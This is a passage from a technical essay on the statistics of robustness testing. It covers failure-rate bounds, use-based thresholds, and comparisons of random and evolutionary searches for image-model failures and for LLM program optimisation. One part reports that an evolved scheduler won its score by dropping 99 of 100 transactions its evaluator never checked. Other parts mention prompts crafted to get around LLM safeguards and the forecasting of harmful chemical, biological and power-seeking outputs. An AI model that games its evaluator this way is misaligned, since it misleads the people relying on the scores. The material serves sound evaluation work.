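The upper limit for zero failures is 3.7/n here, not 3/n, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. Ten failures give a slightly higher upper limit than the 0.17% for the tenth-lowest draw, because a tester who fixes the accuracy in advance learns only that the eleventh-lowest draw lies above that accuracy, whereas the quantile line is exactly at the tenth.

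The width of an interval depends much more on the number of failures in the sample than on the number of draws. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). At p = 0.1% and 10,000 draws, this is 32%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100,000 draws. Bai and colleagues state the general result that the number of draws needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly as 1/p.

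Nazeri and colleagues point out another weakness. They sampled a language model's answers to one prompt at two temperatures, the setting that controls how random the answers are. At the lower temperature they saw no harmful answers, so the lower limit was zero. At the higher one they saw four, and the limits jumped as harmful answers appeared. A run that finds no failures is therefore always compatible with there being none, a possibility that a search rules out by finding one bad tuple.

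All of this assumes n independent draws, so for P(a) the tester has to count the tuples drawn, not the model runs. Kaur similarly argues that an expert who probes a language model with a hundred prompts, basing each on the last, has run only one trial. By that standard, an evolutionary run of 1,000 evaluations is also one trial.

### Deriving a threshold from use

For a decision about release, the tester can work backwards from how much the model will be used. Suppose people will run a classifier 10 million times over its life, and its owner will accept one expected failure in that time. The tolerable failure probability is then

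1 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁷ per use.

By the rule of three, supporting a threshold of 10⁻⁷ with random tests takes 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million tests if none of them fails. If one fails, the number needed rises to about 47 million. With no failures, the tester needs three tests for every use, at any scale.

One expected failure is also a loose standard. At 10⁻⁷ per use, the chance of at least one failure in 10 million uses is 63%, by the same formula as before. An owner who wants that chance to be no more than 5% needs a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which raises the number of clean tests needed to nearly 600 million. Ten million uses is also not many for a deployed language model. Jones and colleagues note that such models handle billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands, so they extrapolate from the tested sample to the larger scale. At a billion queries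 a day, a rate of 10⁻⁷ means an average of 100 failures a day.

A failure per use is a different event from a bad tuple. P(a) concerns whole tuples, whereas the user's failure rate is an average over single pictures. Write w(T) for the probability that a picture in actual use arrives with the changes in T. The failure rate per use is then

Σ w(T) × (1 − f(M, T, D)), summed over all tuples,

provided D resembles the pictures that users supply. Take a tuple that affects one picture in a million and leaves the classifier at 20% accuracy. It causes 0.8 failures per million uses, or eight in 10 million. That one tuple uses up the owner's allowance eight times over, even though it is a thousand times rarer in use than a 0.1% line would require.

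Thirty million model runs are feasible for a small network. Volpi and Murino's 10,000 draws on each of 1,000 images came to 10 million. But those runs reused the same 1,000 images, with tuples drawn uniformly. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million images drawn independently from actual use, each correctly labeled, and the entire MNIST test set has 10,000. Other evidence can reduce the number needed. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* cites Bayesian methods that combine a run of failure-free tests with prior knowledge about the system, though the conclusion then depends on how good that knowledge is.

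### Severity

The allowance of one failure in 10 million uses doesn't account for how bad the failure is. One simple rule is to keep expected harm constant, so that a failure that does a hundred times as much harm has a tolerable probability a hundred times lower. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that AI developers should eventually state their tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, and finds that none explicitly does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models still mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger precautions when a model becomes able to do certain things. It contrasts this with aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. Testing alone could not support that figure in practice, because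 it would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure.

A more severe failure can also call for more evidence, even if the threshold stays the same. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is p/2. Each test without a failure slightly lowers the odds that the rate is p, multiplying them by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). Kaur decides when to stop testing using a loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. With even starting odds and p = 0.1%, a loss ratio of 2 requires 1,386 tests without a failure, and a loss ratio of 100 requires 9,204.

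For tuples, severity also affects the choice of outcome. Accuracy counts every error equally, so the same 50% accuracy may be a nuisance in a program that sorts holiday photographs but a disaster in a street camera. If some errors are much worse than others, the tester can count only those in the score.

### From the sampling distribution to the distribution in use

To correct a tail probability for the difference between uniform sampling and actual use, the tester weights each random draw by how much more or less often its tuple occurs in use. The probability in use of accuracy a or below is the average, over tuples drawn from q, of

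w(T)/q(T) if f(M, T, D) ≤ a, and 0 otherwise.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses the same identity to estimate probabilities too small for direct sampling. This section uses it only to replace one distribution with another.

In an invented example, a tester sorts tuples into three groups and finds that 0.1% of uniform draws fail. Half of these failures come from tuples that make the picture much darker and flatter, and half from tuples that add a strong colour tint. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the tuples in each group fail at the same rate in use as under uniform sampling.

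| Group of tuples | Share that fails | Uniform draw | Night camera | Office scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much darker and flatter | 5% | 1% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Strong colour tint | 0.1% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| All others | 0 | 49% | 59% | 99.89% |
| **Probability of failure** | | **0.1%** | **2.0%** | **0.0006%** |

For the night camera, the total failure probability is 40% × 5% + 1% × 0.1%, or about 2.0%, which is twenty times the probability under uniform sampling. For the office scanner, failure is about 170 times rarer.

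Reweighting makes the estimate less certain. If the 0.1% came from 10,000 draws, it is based on ten failures, five in each group. For the night camera, each dark failure has a weight of 40 ÷ 1 = 40 and each tinted one 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02, so almost all of the estimate comes from five draws. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.65% to 4.7%, even if the tester knows the shares in use exactly.

The correction also fails for any condition that q never produces. Volpi and Murino's list has no rain or motion blur, so no weighting can account for them. Kaur argues more generally that finding no failures under the test distribution sets no upper limit on harm in use unless the tester assumes some link between testing and use, because all the failures may lie where the test almost never samples.

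Even good weights go out of date. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recommends counting real inputs of each type after deployment and updating their shares. Pooling the counts from many installed copies makes the update faster. If the model has not changed, the tester can then recalculate the probability of failure from the old accuracies without running the model again. An attacker can shift the distribution much faster. Wu and Hilton observe that rare bad inputs can become far more likely when someone chooses them on purpose, as with prompts written to get around a language model's safeguards. Someone who finds a damaging tuple can apply it to all their pictures, making its probability among those pictures 100%, whatever threshold the tester set.

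### Fixing the threshold before the search

Testers should fix any threshold before the search begins. Otherwise they can easily choose one that gives the verdict they want. If a search brings accuracy down to 23%, a tester can report a failure by setting the threshold at 25% or a pass by setting it at 20%. For this reason, Kaur recommends that laboratories publish their harm categories, detectable rates, sampling plans and decision criteria in advance.

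*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) includes a small worked example that tests how often an automated evaluator raises a false alarm, with a tolerance of 20% fixed beforehand. The evaluator raised no false alarms in 20 independent cases, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on its false-alarm rate, so it passed. The same result would not have been enough to pass with a tolerance of 10%. If the tolerance had been left open until the end, someone could have claimed that the true rate was below 15%, which sounds stricter than the planned test but rests on the same 20 cases.

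The tester should also fix the number of draws in advance. If the tester keeps adding draws until the interval falls below the tolerance, the intervals will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. A quantile line should come from random draws used for nothing else in the comparison. If random search supplies both the line and the result, its best tuple out of 10,000 draws always lies beyond its own 0.1% line, because that line is the tenth-lowest draw.

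## Which search found worse failures in image models?

In all four experiments in their 2019 study, Volpi and Murino found lower accuracies with evolutionary search than with random search. On ordinarily trained models, the difference ranged from 4 to 34 percentage points. The models are small and old, so the results are evidence about the two searches, not about how fragile current models are. The searches also used different numbers of evaluations, which makes some of the differences more convincing than others.

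### The four experiments

For the digit experiment, Volpi and Murino trained six small convolutional networks on MNIST. Random search lowered their average accuracy from 99.3% to 16.0%, and evolutionary search lowered it to 12.2%. Two simpler tests from earlier work lowered it much less. Average accuracy was 43.6% when the images were turned into negatives and 97.9% when their colours were randomly shifted.

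The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and three networks of a type that was then close to the best available. The third used three networks that label the CamVid street scenes. In the fourth, Volpi and Murino tested a ready-made face-detection tool on four samples of 1,000 celebrity photographs. Each photograph shows one face, so accuracy is the share of photographs in which the tool finds the face.

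| Model under test | Clean accuracy | Lowest, random search | Lowest, evolutionary search | Random evaluations | Evolutionary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, N = 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% ± 2.4 | 12.2% ± 2.8 | 10,000 | 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, N = 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% ± 2.6 | 56.5% ± 14.9 | 1,000 | 3 × 1,010 = 3,030 |
| CamVid street scenes, N = 5 | 86.2% | 45.8% ± 2.7 | 31.1% ± 1.3 | 500 | 3 × 510 = 1,530 |
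| Face detector, N = 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% ± 1.0 | 70.5% ± 6.9 | 15,000 | 6 × 1,010 = 6,060 |
| Face detector, N = 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% ± 1.4 | 17.4% ± 13.4 | 15,000 | 6 × 1,010 = 6,060 |

The ± figures are standard deviations, in percentage points, over the networks or, for the face detector, over the four samples of photographs.

On the digits, random search found a drop of 83 points from the clean accuracy, and evolutionary search found a drop of 87. A tester who had run only random search would have reached nearly the same conclusion about these networks. On the face detector, random search found a drop only about half as large as evolutionary search did, with either three or five transformations.

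### Counting the evaluations

Each evolutionary figure in the table is the best of three or six runs on the same model and images, while each random figure comes from a single run, so the last two columns give totals across all runs. Compared with random search, evolutionary search had about three times the budget on CIFAR-10 and CamVid, but only 60% as much on the digits and 40% as much on the faces.

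So was the extra budget responsible for the differences on CIFAR-10 and CamVid? Volpi and Murino didn't run random search for longer, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose the tail thins out exponentially, so that tuples become e (about 2.7) times rarer with every further b points of accuracy lost. Tripling the number of random draws then lowers the expected minimum by

b × ln 3 ≈ 1.10b,

while the standard deviation of the minimum, from one random search to another, is

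πb/√6 ≈ 1.28b.

Tripling the budget should therefore gain about 0.86 standard deviations. Random search had a standard deviation of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CamVid, so three times as many draws would have gained it a little over two points on each. The actual differences were 15.9 and 14.7 points. This estimate is crude because three networks are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and because a few exceptionally damaging tuples would make extra draws help more than the exponential curve implies. Still, the larger budget probably explains only a small part of either difference.

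The CIFAR-10 result has a different weakness, a standard deviation of 14.9 points across only three networks. The published mean and standard deviation would fit evolutionary results of 39%, 65% and 65%, in which case evolutionary search did better than random search on every network. They would equally fit 48%, 48% and 74%, in which case it did no better on one network, despite having three times the budget.

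There is no such doubt about CamVid. The three accuracies from evolutionary search have a mean of 31.1% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so none can be above 33%, and the same reasoning puts every random result at 42% or higher. Evolutionary search therefore found worse failures on all three networks. However, Volpi and Murino used the same 30 street scenes to choose each tuple and to measure the published accuracy, so part of the damage may be specific to those scenes. This affects both searches, though the one that tries more tuples has more chances to find one that happens to work well on those scenes in particular.

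The face detector with five transformations gives the clearest evidence for evolutionary search, which had less than half of random search's budget and still ended 34 points lower. The standard deviation was 13.4 points, but all four evolutionary results must have been 41% or lower and all four random results 49% or higher, so evolutionary search found worse failures on every sample of photographs.

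Bad luck is also unlikely to explain why random search did worse. It drew 60,000 tuples across the four samples, and none came close to 17.4% accuracy. By the rule of three, the probability of drawing a tuple that damaging is at most about 0.005%, averaged over the four samples. A random search with 6,060 evaluations, the same number as evolutionary search, would then find one at most 26% of the time.

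With three transformations, evolutionary search gained only 8 points over random search on the same tool. The published figures don't rule out that random search won on one of the four samples. On the digits, evolutionary search gained less than 4 points, though with a smaller budget. The standard deviations were 2.4 and 2.8, so it may not have won on every network.

### How fast does evolutionary search pass the 0.1% line?

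Volpi and Murino claim that evolutionary search passes the 0.1% line on the digits after about 310 evaluations. Random search needs 1,000 on average, so evolutionary search would be about three times as fast. The saving is useful but moderate, since 310 random draws pass the line 27% of the time.

The figure of 310 comes from a curve of the lowest accuracy found so far, averaged over six runs. The point where this average crosses the line is not the same as the average time a run takes to cross it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line is at 25% accuracy. If three runs have reached 12% and the other three are still at 36%, the average is 24%, so the curve has crossed the line although half of the runs have not. If five runs have reached 20% and one is stuck at 60%, the average is almost 27%, so the curve is still above the line although five of the six runs have crossed it.

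The strength of the claim depends on how many of the six runs had crossed the line by 310 evaluations. If all six had, the evidence would be strong, because six random searches of the same length would all cross it only about once in 2,800 attempts. If only three had, the evidence would be weak, because at least three of six random searches would cross it about 20% of the time. A better report would list the number of evaluations at which each run first crossed the line, and which runs never did.

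The final accuracies are better evidence of evolutionary search's advantage than the 0.1% line, because random search often passes that line too. On the digits, evolutionary search reached a lower average accuracy with 6,000 evaluations than random search did with 10,000, and the lowest of 10,000 random draws typically lies far beyond the 0.1% line.

### Training on the tuples

A tester may use damaging tuples to repair the model as well as to judge it. Volpi and Murino tested such repair with a training procedure that keeps a list of tuples, starting with only "leave the image alone". The procedure applies a tuple drawn from the list to each training image. At regular intervals, it searches for a tuple that damages the current network and adds it to the list. For the digits, it did this 100 times, with 10,000 training steps between searches.

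Each random search used 100 evaluations and each evolutionary search used 110, so the budgets were almost equal. Volpi and Murino also trained networks on tuples drawn at random, without any search. They then attacked all the trained networks with both searches, using the same settings as before.

| How the network was trained | MNIST: random / evolutionary | CIFAR-10: random / evolutionary | CamVid: random / evolutionary |
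|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.0% / 12.2% | 72.4% / 56.5% | 45.8% / 31.1% |
| With random tuples | 94.1% / 92.7% | 89.9% / 86.2% | 81.2% / 81.1% |
| With tuples from random search | 97.7% / 97.9% | 90.4% / 86.7% | 82.5% / 82.4% |
| With tuples from evolutionary search | 97.9% / 97.7% | 91.5% / 91.3% | 82.0% / 82.2% |

Most of the improvement came from simply training on random tuples. On the digits, searching for damaging tuples added another 4 or 5 points, but it hardly mattered which search found them. Evolutionary search seems to have helped more than random search only on CIFAR-10, where networks trained on its tuples kept 91.3% accuracy under evolutionary attack, compared with 86.7% for networks trained on tuples from random search. But the 86.7% figure has a standard deviation of 5 points over three networks, so a single weak network could account for most of the difference.

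The digit networks retrained with the two searches also did about equally well on images from other sources. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, networks trained with random search reached 47.4% accuracy and those trained with evolutionary search 48.9%, with standard deviations near 5 points. Ordinary training gave 36.5% and random tuples 39.5%. On three other digit sets, the two searches were within a point of each other. For the CIFAR-10 networks, evolutionary search was 0.8 points ahead on one of two further sets of photographs and 0.8 behind on the other.

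With 110 evaluations, evolutionary search completes only ten generations after its initial population. The network also keeps improving, and selection by 1/f barely favors one tuple over another when all of them leave accuracy high. This may be why the two searches produced such similar networks, but it is also possible that fairly damaging tuples are enough for training and the very worst ones add no benefit.

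The same weakness appears when the searches are run on the finished networks. On digit networks trained with tuples from random search, evolutionary search lowered accuracy to 97.9% and random search lowered it to 97.7%. On the CamVid networks trained with evolutionary tuples, random search again found a slightly lower accuracy, with a third of the evaluations. When a network no longer has severe failures in the search space, evolutionary search has little to build on and loses the lead it had on the untreated networks.

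### Later studies

*Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, by Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter, is one of the few later image studies that give the two methods the same number of evaluations. They rendered 56 traffic signs in 3D and gave each search 225 evaluations to find a scene setting that made a classifier misread the sign. Their evolutionary method was CMA-ES. The search controlled seven camera and light parameters in the smaller version and 17 in the larger one, including the colour of the light and the shininess of the sign. Each parameter could move by 20% of its range.

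With seven parameters, the classifier still read 60% of the signs correctly after random search and 53% after CMA-ES. With 17 parameters, it read 38% and 32%. The two searches had exactly equal budgets in both cases. The differences are small in absolute terms, because the test set has one held-out scene for each of 56 signs, and 7% of 56 is about four. Venkatesh and colleagues search separately for each image, so the percentages reflect how many signs have some harmful setting nearby, not what one setting does to all of them.

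Both searches missed many failures. When Venkatesh and colleagues tried a grid of about 16,000 settings per image in the seven-parameter version, accuracy fell to 35%, which was 18 points lower than with CMA-ES. The gap between CMA-ES and random search was only 7 points.

Venkatesh and colleagues' training results favour evolutionary search much more clearly than Volpi and Murino's do. Networks trained on cases found by CMA-ES kept 89% accuracy under the strongest seven-parameter attack, compared with 73% for those trained on cases from random search. With 17 parameters, the figures were 38% and 31%. Venkatesh and colleagues used twice as many evaluations per search as Volpi and Murino did during training, and they ran a separate search for each image. Either difference might explain why the choice of search mattered more.

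Training a model on the failures a search finds does not always help. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 failures found by CMA-ES to 100,000 artificial training points, and CMA-ES found failures just as often afterwards.

*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a much newer paper, isolates what the search gains from a graded score. It attacks Jev, a model that answers questions about images in a fixed form, such as a probability, a choice from a list or a box around an object. The attacks include misleading text, false annotations, rotation and changes of perspective. The search mutates and recombines the attacks' settings. It ranks candidates first by how many right answers they turn wrong, and then by a score for how close the remaining answers came to being wrong.

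The full search succeeded on 50.8% of the questions that the model had answered correctly, averaged over the four question types, and used 7.2 queries per image. Without the score for near misses, it succeeded on 38.6% and used 13.6 queries per image under the same maximum budget. This weaker version is not random search, because it still mutates and recombines settings. But mutation and recombination helped little in these attacks without the score. Fixed attacks with no search succeeded on about 36%, so search added less than 3 points without the score and nearly 15 with it.

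Zeng and colleagues also looked for single settings that work on many images, which is closer to Volpi and Murino's problem. They chose the settings on one set of images, then tested them unchanged on new images from the same kinds of scene. The attacks succeeded on 33.2% of questions. Volpi and Murino's accuracies come from the images used in the search, so they don't show whether the failures carry over to new images.

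Some studies report a random baseline that is much weaker than random search. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used CMA-ES in *Eva-VLA* to find object positions, lighting and patch placements that make robot-control models fail. OpenVLA failed 56% of the time when objects were rotated at random and 83% when CMA-ES chose the rotations. For a newer model, π0.5, the figures were 35% and 86%. Liu and colleagues conclude that random changes are not enough to test a model's robustness.

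That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. CMA-ES could evaluate up to 500 candidates in its search for harmful rotations, ten in each of up to 50 rounds, while the random figure describes random draws with no selection among them. A fairer comparison would use the most harmful of 500 random settings. Selection made a large difference in Volpi and Murino's digit experiments, where a typical random tuple barely affects the networks but the worst of 10,000 lowers their accuracy to 16%.

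Other comparisons change more than the search method. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, used a genetic algorithm to design wrinkles that mislead models trained on images and text, and compared the results with attacks based on shadows and lighting. If the wrinkles do more damage, that may be because wrinkles are more harmful than shadows, whatever method chose them. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) gave both of its searches the same number of evaluations, and its evolutionary algorithm produced more successful attacks than a local search with many restarts in every class of MNIST and CIFAR-10. But local search tries small changes around its current best candidate, so, unlike random search, it uses earlier results.

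Random search can also use a little of that information. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) drew ten random poses of a 3D object at each of 30 distances from the camera, because early trials had shown that distance strongly affected the classifier. It then limited further random draws to the range between the two most harmful distances. A step like this takes very little effort to add, and the resulting search would be harder for evolutionary search to beat than the uniform draws that Volpi and Murino used.

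## How does the search budget change what is found?

Random search improves more slowly the longer it runs, because each new draw is less likely than the last to beat the best result so far. Evolutionary search tends to improve quickly at first and then stall, and how soon it stalls depends on how the tester divides the budget. Which method does better can therefore depend on the budget at which they are compared.

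### What more random draws buy

The positions of n random draws, each the share of the sampling distribution that does at least as much damage as the draw, cut the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps. No gap has any reason to be longer than the others, so each has an average length of 1/(n + 1). The most damaging draw is at the end of the first gap, and its average position is therefore

1/(n + 1).

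The worst of 99 random draws falls, on average, at the edge of the worst 1% of all possible draws, and the worst of 999 falls at the edge of the worst 0.1%. Reaching failures that are ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many draws.

As a random search continues, it sets new records less often, where a record is a draw that scores lower than all earlier ones. If we ignore ties, the nth independent draw sets a record with probability 1/n. A search of n draws therefore sets 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n records on average, which is about 7.5 in the first 1,000 draws and only 2.3 more in the next 9,000.

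How much worse the failure gets depends on the shape of the tail. The table gives, for four invented classifiers, the accuracy that one draw in n falls below.

| Shape of the tail | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: each tenfold step costs 10 points | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Levelling off: each step is half the last | 70% | 60% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Steepening: each step is 1.5 times the last | 70% | 60% | 45% | 22.5% |
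| Straight, plus a separate weakness that one draw in 50,000 hits | 70% | 60% | 49% | 10% |

A tester with 1,000 draws could hardly tell these classifiers apart. With 100,000 draws, the record would fall by less than 8 points on the second classifier and by about 50 on the fourth.

If the tail is straight, we can also estimate how many evaluations random search would need to match evolutionary search. On the CamVid street scenes, random search ended 14.7 points behind. By the rough method used earlier for tripled budgets, a tenfold increase would gain it a little under 5 points. Closing the gap would take three tenfold increases, or about 500,000 evaluations instead of 500. With a tail like the third or fourth in the table, random search would need far fewer.

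### Why evolutionary search stalls

An evolutionary search can improve quickly while its population still holds different damaging elements that it has not yet combined. As the members become more alike, crossover produces fewer new combinations. Selection makes members more alike, but a small population becomes more alike even without selection, because by chance some members leave several copies and others leave none. With Volpi and Murino's population of ten and mutation rate of 0.1, if parents were chosen at random, two members would come to share the element in a given place about 30% of the time. The figure would be about 4% in a population of 100, and it is 0.5% for two tuples drawn at random.

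Suppose selection goes further and all ten members become copies of one three-element tuple. About 73% of children are then exact copies, and another 24% differ from the original in one place. There are 3 × 210 = 630 such neighbours, and the search tries about 2.4 per generation, so testing them all would take about 260 generations even without repeats. An evolutionary curve can stay flat for a long time while a more damaging tuple is one change away, so a flat curve is poor evidence that the search has found the most damaging tuple.

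### Dividing a fixed budget

An evolutionary search with R restarts requires R × P × (K + 1) evaluations. Volpi and Murino used six restarts of 1,000 evaluations each on the digits, but other values of R, P and K could have produced very different searches with the same total of 6,000.

| Restarts R | Population P | Generations K | Tuples drawn at random | Average position of the best of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
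| 1 | 10 | 599 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 6 | 10 | 99 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 59 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 60 | 10 | 9 | 600 | 0.17% |
| 1 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 0.017% |

The last row is random search, provided the tester records the initial population's scores. Rows further down the table use more of the budget on starting points and less on improving them. A larger population keeps more variety within a run, while restarts protect against a whole run settling in a poor region. The tester can run restarts in parallel on separate machines, but each generation within a run has to wait for the one before.

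Whether to restart an evolutionary search or continue it depends on how the chance of success grows with the length of the run. Suppose a run of 1,000 evaluations finds a severe failure 30% of the time. The probability that at least one of two such runs finds it is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, so continuing is better only if a single run of 2,000 evaluations finds it more than 51% of the time. The tester can't know these probabilities without many runs. Random search has the practical advantage of avoiding this decision, because the tester only chooses when to stop.

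Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured the trade-off between longer runs and more runs over a grid of budgets. Their tasks are program optimisation, not failure finding. A language model writes and revises programs, an evaluator scores them, and an evolutionary strategy selects which programs the model should revise next. The study is relevant to failure search only because both use the same kind of loop and involve the same trade-off.

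The study compared three strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. Three tasks come from computer systems: PRISM (scheduling work on servers that run language models), Cloudcast (sending data to many places cheaply) and transaction scheduling. The other two are geometry problems. Each strategy ran from 40 independent starts, called seeds, for 200 iterations per seed, producing one new program per iteration. Oved and colleagues used the logs to calculate the expected best score for each number of seeds k and iterations t, averaging over all the ways to choose k seeds from the 40.

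The best way to split the budget between seeds and iterations varied. On PRISM, at about a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 seeds of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 seeds of 22. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve did best with only 40 iterations per seed, even at the full budget, so the usual single long run would have wasted most of its proposals.

The ranking of the strategies changed too. On Cloudcast, EvoX was last with one seed and first with 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. On one of the geometry problems, AdaEvolve led with one seed and EvoX led with 40. These reversals are uncertain because each strategy had only 40 runs, so its result at 40 seeds depends on its single best run. Another 40 seeds might change the ranking, but the warning about single-seed comparisons would still apply.

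The larger budget also revealed a fault in the scoring. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler scored more than four times as high as any earlier result because it scheduled only one transaction out of 100 and dropped the rest, and the evaluator didn't check for dropped transactions. A failure search can have the same problem, since more evaluations give it more chances to find a tuple that scores well just by making the digits unreadable.

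### What counts as an equal budget?

Counting evaluations is a fair way to compare two searches over tuples as long as both use the same number of images per evaluation, because the model runs take the same compute however the search chose the tuple. It is no longer fair when proposing a candidate also takes a lot of compute. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that program searches should report tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

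In 600 logged runs of the same three strategies, each proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on strategy and task. An independent sample, which the model writes from the task description alone, used 4,000 to 6,000. Proposals use more tokens because an evolutionary prompt also includes the program to be revised and some earlier ones. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolutionary search nearly six times the compute.

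Oved and colleagues compared evolution with independent sampling at equal token budgets, after removing programs that cheated the scorer. Evolution won by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of task and strategy, and by 23 to 28% on the other three, which all came from one geometry problem. They conclude that the margin used to justify evolutionary systems is often an accounting artefact.

By the paper's own figures, once the cheating programs had been removed, comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs reduced evolution's average lead only from about 8.5% to 6.9%. The audit that removed those programs had a much larger effect, cutting one apparent fivefold advantage to 2 or 3%. Giving independent sampling six times as many samples helped so little because it had already reached diminishing returns. The last doubling of its budget did not improve the best score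 on one task and improved it by at most 3.6% on the others.

Evolutionary search was still improving when the comparison stopped, so a larger budget might have widened its lead. The lead also depended on the language model. On the three systems tasks, at equal tokens, it averaged 30% with gemini-2.5-flash but was close to zero with gpt-5-mini, the model used for most of the figures.

### More candidates or more images?

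A tester with a million model runs can score 1,000 tuples on 1,000 images each, or 33,000 tuples on 30 images each. The second plan explores the tail more deeply but measures each tuple less accurately. If a tuple leaves true accuracy f and the tester scores it on m independently drawn images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(f(1 − f)/m).

At f = 50%, this is about 9 points on 30 images and 1.6 points on 1,000.

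Searches make these errors worse because they keep the tuple with the lowest measured accuracy, which tends to be one whose images happened to give a score below the true accuracy. If 1,000 tuples all have a true accuracy of exactly 50% and their errors are independent, the lowest measured accuracy will be on average 3.2 standard errors too low. It would be about 20% with 30 images per tuple and about 45% with 1,000.

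Scoring every tuple on the same images reduces this exaggeration, because an image that is hard under every tuple lowers all the scores together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the exaggeration halves, to about 15 points and 2.5 points. It also shrinks when one tuple is far more damaging than the rest, because that tuple would be selected on almost any sample.

For Volpi and Murino's 30 CamVid scenes, the 9-point figure is an upper limit, because each scene's score is a graded share of its 172,800 pixels. The pixels in a scene are far from independent, though, so the evaluation is still based on 30 scenes, not five million separate answers.

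Testing more candidates can be worth the extra noise because it can find a worse failure, even though it measures that failure much less accurately. In the straight tail from the first table, each tenfold step lowers accuracy by 10 points. If errors are independent, the plan with 1,000 images would typically find a tuple whose true accuracy is near 60%, and would measure it almost correctly. The plan with 30 images would typically find one whose true accuracy is near 54%, but would measure it as about 35%.

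Retesting the winner on images the search didn't use corrects for the luck in its original score. Scoring it again on the same images would give the same result. For the digit classifier, 9,000 of the 10,000 test images were left over. A retest on all of them would take as much computation as nine evaluations and have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points at 12% accuracy. The CamVid search left 203 test scenes unused. The CIFAR-10 search used the entire test set, so a retest there would need photographs from elsewhere.

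A tester can also retest the 20 or 50 tuples with the lowest scores, in case noise has pushed the truly worst one down the list. Picking the lowest of the retested scores brings back some of the exaggeration, so the final figure should come from a third set of images. Oved and colleagues took a similar precaution with transaction scheduling, where each evaluation used one random workload. They re-evaluated the best program from every seed.

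### Forecasting failures beyond the budget

Some failures are too rare to find with any practical number of random draws. Jones and colleagues try to forecast them by extrapolating from the tail of the tested sample. Instead of a tuple's accuracy, they use a query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the query makes a language model produce an unwanted answer. Because p can take any value from 0 to 1, it provides information even if every answer in the test was harmless.

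The method first converts p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a higher score. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, says that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the tail is close to a straight line:

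log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that one query in n should exceed,

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and reversing the conversion gives the probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability p of 0.1% and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 reaches 4.6% and one in 100,000 reaches 13%, so a tester who had never seen a probability above 1% would forecast one of 13%.

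To test this on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured p as the probability of a specific harmful answer or keyword, which can be computed in only one pass through the model. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For misaligned actions, the inputs were system prompts that set up an assistant for some job, and p was the probability that the model chose, for example, the power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question.

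The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means wrong by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, not only the highest.

| Forecast | Straight-line tail | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest p among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
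| Misaligned actions: highest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts with p above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Yet 72% of the forecasts of the highest p in the misuse tests were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Larger evaluation sets reduced the error from about 2 orders of magnitude for 100 queries to about 1.3 for 1,000.

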